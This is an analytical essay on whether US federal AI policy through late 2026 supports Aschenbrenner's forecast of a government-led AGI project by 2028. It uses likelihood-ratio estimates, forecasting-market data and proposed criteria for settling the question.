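Defenders of the forecast can reasonably reply that these events were not frightening enough. The agents attacked companies and ended up on government websites, but the visa applications were unsuccessful, and the State Department said its systems were never compromised. Aschenbrenner had in mind attacks on critical systems. In November, officials feared a serious attack on banks, power or emergency services but had not yet faced one.

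The reply makes the forecast harder to test, because anyone can call a shock too small after it fails to produce a takeover. The forecast's defenders should therefore say in advance what kind of shock would be large enough. An AI attack that shut down part of the power grid would be a fair example, as would proof that China had stolen the weights of a leading model.

The Nvidia affair partly tested how the government would respond to espionage. On October 29, The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company and major Nvidia customer, was a Chinese intelligence asset close to Jensen Huang. Huang resigned on November 12. The Commerce Department closed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips abroad and blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies. Members of both parties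 pushed for stricter export controls in the annual defense bill. But Trump and Vance pressed Nvidia's directors to bring Huang back, and the directors reinstated him within 11 days.

Aschenbrenner expected the discovery of Chinese spies to harden official attitudes toward the industry. The government answered a suspected spying case at the most important American chip company with trade restrictions, but President Trump, contrary to this forecast, used his influence to reinstate the chief executive. The case is an imperfect test of the forecast because the allegations concerned access to chips, and nobody had shown that a frontier model was missing.

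### Is the response unfinished?

The response is incomplete. The task force has until February to report, the new Congress meets in January, and the FTC has not announced a result. The atomic bomb project began with a small committee, and the full-scale effort came more than two years later. On that timetable, a task force in October 2026 could be followed by a government AGI project before the end of 2028.

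Covid, Aschenbrenner's other precedent, fits less well because the government responded to it within weeks. Five months after the attack on Hugging Face, no law yet required companies to file the incident reports the federal government had demanded, and officials had moved from threats toward legal protection for companies that report. The response became milder as the shock receded, as usually happens after an ordinary industrial accident.

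The February recommendations should help show whether the government has been slow to start taking control of AI development or prefers to leave companies in charge. If the Force proposes a self-regulatory organization and incident reports, it will be leaving the companies in charge while giving officials better information. If it requests authority to halt training runs, or money to train a model on government machines, that would be a clear change of direction, even if Congress refused.

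### An intelligence director in charge

Putting the Director of National Intelligence in charge of AI policy can look like a turn toward national security control. Clayton oversees the country's intelligence agencies. Michael, a Pentagon official, is designing the channel developers will use to report their failures, and the National Security Agency helped write the guidance on what to report. In November the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office. Its head, Cameron Stanley, said its mission was to use "sovereign Super Intelligence to ensure decisive military superiority", according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

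Most of this evidence is weaker than it sounds. The Pentagon said the new name would not affect the office's existing programs or its work with industry. One of Clayton's three vice chairs runs consumer protection, and another runs federal personnel. Clayton made his career in corporate law and financial regulation, and his proposals so far resemble the SEC's methods more than the military's. He also said the FTC or the Justice Department would handle any wrongdoing, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*.

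The appointment could matter more in a later crisis. If China stole a leading model in 2027, the officials already in contact with the labs would include the head of the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon official who spent 2026 demanding that Anthropic accept the military's terms. They would be more likely than a commerce or consumer-protection official to propose that the government take over AGI development.

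## How far the record should move the forecast

Federal policy since 2024 can make Aschenbrenner's forecast more or less likely, but it can't prove him right or wrong yet because the forecast period runs until the end of 2028. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much the policy record should change the forecast's probability.

### Turning the record into a probability

A likelihood ratio measures how far a piece of evidence should move a forecast. Here it is the probability of seeing the federal record if a government project is coming, divided by the probability of seeing the same record if none is. A ratio of 1 means the record is equally likely either way, so the forecast should not change. A ratio below 1 should lower the forecast probability of a project.

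The IAPS workshop's 34% can serve as a starting point, though only for illustration, because that forecast runs to the end of 2035. Suppose a record like the present one would turn up 60% of the time if a project were coming and 90% of the time if none were. The ratio is then two thirds, and the calculation has three steps:

1. Turn the starting probability into odds. A 34% chance for and a 66% chance against give odds of 0.515.
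2. Multiply the odds by the ratio, which gives 0.343.
3. Turn the odds back into a probability. Dividing 0.343 by 1.343 gives about 26%.

A more skeptical reader might think that a government moving toward an AGI project would look this passive only 27% of the time. The likelihood ratio would then be 0.3, and the probability would fall to about 13%.

The lower ratio is hard to defend because it assumes that governments usually reveal such plans years ahead. The US did not do so with the atomic bomb, and Aschenbrenner predicted that Washington would seem asleep. A ratio of two thirds is closer to what the evidence supports.

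The starting probability affects the final forecast more than the ratio does. The participants' average 90% interval ran from 11% to 61%, and a ratio of two thirds lowers those bounds to 8% and 51%. Two people who fully agree about what the federal record means could still be more than 40 points apart.

The government's interventions in 2026 push the forecast back up. If the threats against Anthropic, its exclusion from Pentagon contracts and the export controls on Fable 5 were 1.5 times as likely with a project coming as without one, they would offset the quiet years and return the forecast from 26% to 34%.

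That is probably too generous, because most of those measures lapsed or lost in court, and a government can bully a supplier without having a plan for AGI. Investors also seem to have expected the pressure to pass. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a contract that tracks Anthropic's expected value at its stock market listing fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion after the Pentagon called the company a supply chain risk, then recovered within a day or two. But a company can stay valuable while officials gain power over it. A ratio of about 1.2 seems fairer, which would raise the forecast from 26% to 29%.

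### Why timing matters

The likelihood ratio for the quiet years depends on when people expected a project to start. If none is coming, a quiet record is certain. If one is coming by the end of 2028, the chance that it has not started yet equals the share of the start-date probability that people placed on the time remaining.

If the 34% was spread evenly over the four and a half years from mid-2024 to the end of 2028, the two and a half years that have passed without a project remove about 19 of the 34 percentage points and leave 15. The 66 points for no project stay the same, so the new probability is 15 out of 81, or about 19%.

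Now suppose instead that all 34 points lay between now and the end of 2028. The quiet years used up none of them, so the probability is still 34%. The table adds a case in between and shows what another quiet year would do:

| Where the 34 points lay | December 2026 | After a quiet 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly from mid-2024 to the end of 2028 | 19% | 10% |
| One third before now, the rest evenly over 2027 and 2028 | 26% | 15% |
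| All of it evenly over 2027 and 2028 | 34% | 20% |

The middle row gives the same answer as a likelihood ratio of two thirds, because two thirds of the probability falls in years still to come. Applying both the row and the ratio would count the same quiet years twice.

Aschenbrenner's dates fit the bottom row, since he expected The Project to get under way between late 2026 and 2028. Other forecasters put more of the probability early. In December 2024, Metaculus forecasters answering Anthony's question about a Manhattan or Apollo project for AGI put a quarter of their probability before October 2025. In February 2025, a Manifold market, *By what year will the first AI lab be nationalized*, matched the middle shape almost exactly, with a 10% chance of nationalization by the end of 2026 and 31% by the end of 2028. Only three people had traded, so the match is a coincidence and weak evidence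 on its own.

Someone who defends the bottom row doesn't have to lower their forecast because of the quiet years, but their probability has to fall from 34% to about 20% if 2027 passes without a project, and it falls faster after that.

The workshop's 34% forecast covers a longer window than Aschenbrenner's, so only part of it applies to his. The participants answered in 2025, when they had already seen the first part of the quiet period, and some of their 34 points lay after 2028. If the points were spread evenly from mid-2025 to the end of 2035, only six or seven would fall in 2027 and 2028. That estimate is too low, because a project has to start before it produces anything. But a 2026 Metaculus listing gave November 2030 as the median date for the first general AI system, nearly two years after Aschenbrenner's window closes. If officials act only when AGI is close, part of the probability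 falls in the next president's term.

### Aschenbrenner's steps against the record

Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, scored the whole of *Situational Awareness* in May 2026. He found that most of the forecasts about technology, power and infrastructure had come true or were on course, while most of the political ones were unfulfilled or had gone into reverse. He called the political verdict provisional because some deadlines had not passed. By December the government part of the forecast stood as follows:

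| Step | Due | Score | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI beats PhDs at raw problem-solving | 2025/26 | Met | On a graduate-level science benchmark, the top score rose from about 60% when he wrote to 94% in May 2026 |
| AI brings big companies over $100 billion a year, and some are worth $10 trillion | 2025/26 | Partly met | Anthropic's third quarter came to $68 billion a year; Nvidia was worth $5.2 trillion in May |
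| Labs leak key AGI breakthroughs to China | By June 2026 | Missed, on public evidence | Allegations of spying, but no proof of a stolen breakthrough |
| A terrifying demonstration | Before the mood changes | Partly met | Agents attacked real companies, though not critical systems |
| Washington turns somber | Around 2026/27 | Partly met | New task forces, but a President who calls the warnings a hoax |
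| Officials ask whether to start an AGI Manhattan Project | Around 2026/27 | Partly met | A commission and two senators raised the idea early; the White House has not |
| Clusters costing over $100 billion, and agents that widely automate office work | 2027/28 | Not yet due | Much of Stargate's capacity should arrive in 2028 |
| The Project gets under way | Late 2026 to 2028 | Not yet due | No public sign |
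| Labs merge, and researchers move to a secure site | With The Project | Not yet due | No public sign |
| Congress appropriates trillions | With The Project | Not yet due | Both chambers rejected $1.2 billion |
| Democracies form a coalition | With The Project | Not yet due | Dubach found policy moving the other way |

The demonstrations may be getting more alarming. On November 30 Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to protect data for decades, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. Experts said the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers set up an emergency group to review it.

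People outside government have also called for nationalization, including in the essay on Schneier on Security in August and in Ackerman (2026), *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, in October, but they are not the frightened officials Aschenbrenner had in mind. The administration's mood is closer to that of the Justice Department's task force memorandum, which favors proposals that promote the technology "without burdensome regulation", as National Law Review quotes it.

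Dubach attributes the split to Aschenbrenner's method of telling one vivid, dated story, which he thinks works for processes that follow regular trends, such as the growth of computing power, but works badly where elections and coalitions decide the outcome. That is plausible, though the political forecasts also have the latest deadlines, so the comparison favours the technical ones. Dubach also scores Aschenbrenner on "full nationalisation", which is stricter than the text requires because Aschenbrenner said The Project did not need it.

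The forecast's accurate technical predictions are reasons both to raise and to lower the estimate. If AI is arriving nearly on schedule, the US government is more likely to become alarmed before 2029. But it has already seen much of what was supposed to alarm it, and it responded with a voluntary accord.

Dubach also doubts one of the triggers, theft. He argues that China's labs caught up mostly by reading published papers and reverse engineering, on much smaller budgets, and that a secure site would not have prevented this. If he is right, the dramatic theft that Aschenbrenner thought would probably set off The Project is less likely. The theft of a model far ahead of anything China could build would still matter, though.

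### What forecasting platforms say

Forecasts of government control have hardly moved:

| Question | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Will a government project develop the first AGI? (Metaculus) | 10%, October 2024 | 11%, October 2026 |
| Will the US government take control of any US AI company or project before 2029? (Metaculus) | 20%, November 2025 | 23%, June 2026 |
| Median date for a Manhattan or Apollo project toward AGI (Metaculus) | May 2028, as of December 2024 | February 2028, as of October 2026 |
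| Will the US government take control of Anthropic or its major technologies before 2030? (Manifold) | 22%, September 2024 | 23%, April 2026 |

The Anthropic market is the most surprising of the four, because the second figure comes after Hegseth threatened the company with the Defense Production Act and blacklisted it. The market is small, so perhaps nobody bothered to correct the price. Its rules fit Aschenbrenner's forecast fairly well, since control must be "dominant" but need not be complete, and the market's creator leaned toward counting a case in which the government forced Anthropic to work on a national project.

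The median date for a Manhattan-style project moved three months earlier. If forecasters had only ruled out each month that passed without a project, the median would have moved several years later. Either they saw news that made a project seem more likely, or different people were answering by then (71 had taken part by December 2024, and 89 by October 2025).

Real-money traders have been less steady. Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on events, has a contract on whether the government takes "operational control" of any private AI company or project before 2030. Octagon AI, which analyzes such contracts, recorded the odds falling from 43% to 34% on April 16, 2026 and returning to 43% two days later, and found no news to explain either move. Each nine-point move is larger than most changes to the forecast that the federal record could justify.

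Kalshi's figures may be higher because they cover an extra year and use different wording. Definitions can change these estimates considerably. On Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized*, another very small market, traders gave a 78% chance that at least one frontier company would undergo "soft nationalization" by 2030 and a 47% chance of "hard" nationalization. The Manifold market on the year of the first nationalization excludes any relationship that merely resembles the one between the government and its military contractors. Aschenbrenner expected that kind of relationship, so his forecast could come true without counting as nationalization in that market.

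Traders have also overestimated Congress before. In January 2025 they gave a 32% chance that it would approve funding for a Manhattan Project-style AI initiative by the end of that June, but it did not.

### An estimate

A reasonable estimate is that a government-led project, as IAPS defines it, has about a 20% chance of being under way by the end of 2028. The middle timing case gives 26%, and the interventions of 2026 raise that to about 29%. The workshop's extra seven years then lower it, but by how much is a matter of judgment. Metaculus forecasters' 23% is a useful check because it covers the right years, though for a looser condition. Someone who expected a project to start early could defend 10%, and someone who puts all the probability in the next two years could defend 30%.

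The Project as Aschenbrenner described it is much less likely. Workshop participants gave only 14 of their 34 points to a consortium of labs, and the same share of a 20% chance is about 8%. A consortium would also need trillions of dollars from Congress and a secure site for several hundred researchers, so the chance of all three before 2029 is probably below 5%.

### What would settle the dispute by the end of 2028

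Four kinds of observation would come close to settling the question:

| Observation | Enough to count | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Congress or an agency pays for a frontier training run under government direction | Research grants, or computing to run finished models |
| Authority over training | Officials can decide when a frontier run starts and stops | Incident reports, or a say over releases only |
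| Merged labs | Two or more frontier developers pool researchers and compute in a project that the government leads | Shared standards or a joint testing body |
| Transfer of a model | The government holds a frontier model and can use it as it wishes | A subscription, or a copy for testing only |

Authority and transfer matter most, and both have to cover the same model. An appropriation for a training run and a merger of the labs are strong supporting evidence, because neither would happen without a decision about who was in charge. Which agency is in charge matters less. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports that workshop participants put the chance of military or intelligence control at 46% if there were a project, against 54% for a civilian department such as Energy.

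Some developers are already asking for part of the authority. On November 30 Amodei suggested that the government should be able to block training runs as well as releases, and that companies should have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Sacks dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large labs can afford and startups cannot. If Congress passed it, officials could stop training runs, a power Biden never sought. They would still have no say over when a run starts and no copy of the model, so Aschenbrenner's defenders could claim at most that one of his conditions was half met.

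The idea of merging the labs has also come up inside the industry. Inc. Russia, relaying an October 2026 report by The Information, said Altman had described three possible futures to his staff. In one, the big labs join or work under a single organization that supplies models to member countries. Altman named this plan after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had earlier compared such an organization to CERN, the European physics laboratory. The others were an international inspection agency, and a single developer so far ahead that it stops sharing computing power with its rivals. OpenAI's leaders want to choose a position within a year. Merging the labs into an international organization would not by itself put Washington in charge, so it would count for the forecast only if American officials controlled the organization's training runs.

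The dispute could also end early in the skeptics' favor. If investigators proved that China had stolen a leading model, and officials believed the finding but still left the companies in charge for a year, the central mechanism of the forecast would have failed. It would also have failed if officials accepted that a company had built AGI and let the company keep control. If none of the four observations has appeared by December 31, 2028, the dated claim is false, unless there is a secret project.

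Two earlier tests come in February 2027, when the Super Intelligence Force's recommendations and the President's budget request for 2028 are due. If either includes a proposal for federal training runs, 20% will be too low.

### What each position should concede

The skeptics should concede now that two and a half quiet years are modest evidence against a takeover, enough to lower the forecast from 34% to the twenties or high teens but not to near zero. They should also accept that a contract can amount to a takeover. If the Pentagon gains control of a company's training runs and can use the finished model as it likes, the skeptics will have been wrong, even if the company's shares still trade on the Nasdaq.

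People who think it is too early to judge the forecast can keep most of their confidence in it today, but they should commit to lowering that confidence on a schedule. Anyone who now gives the forecast a 34% chance should be near 20% by the end of 2027 if no government project has started. If there is still no project at the end of 2028, they should accept that the forecast was wrong about the timing.

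Those who see government control without ownership should concede that the government has so far met neither half of the two-part test for a frontier model. If by 2029 officials can block releases and demand reports but cannot direct training, this group will have described the government's role better than either of the other two groups. They will also have to admit that Aschenbrenner was wrong, because he forecast that the government would decide when the next training run begins.
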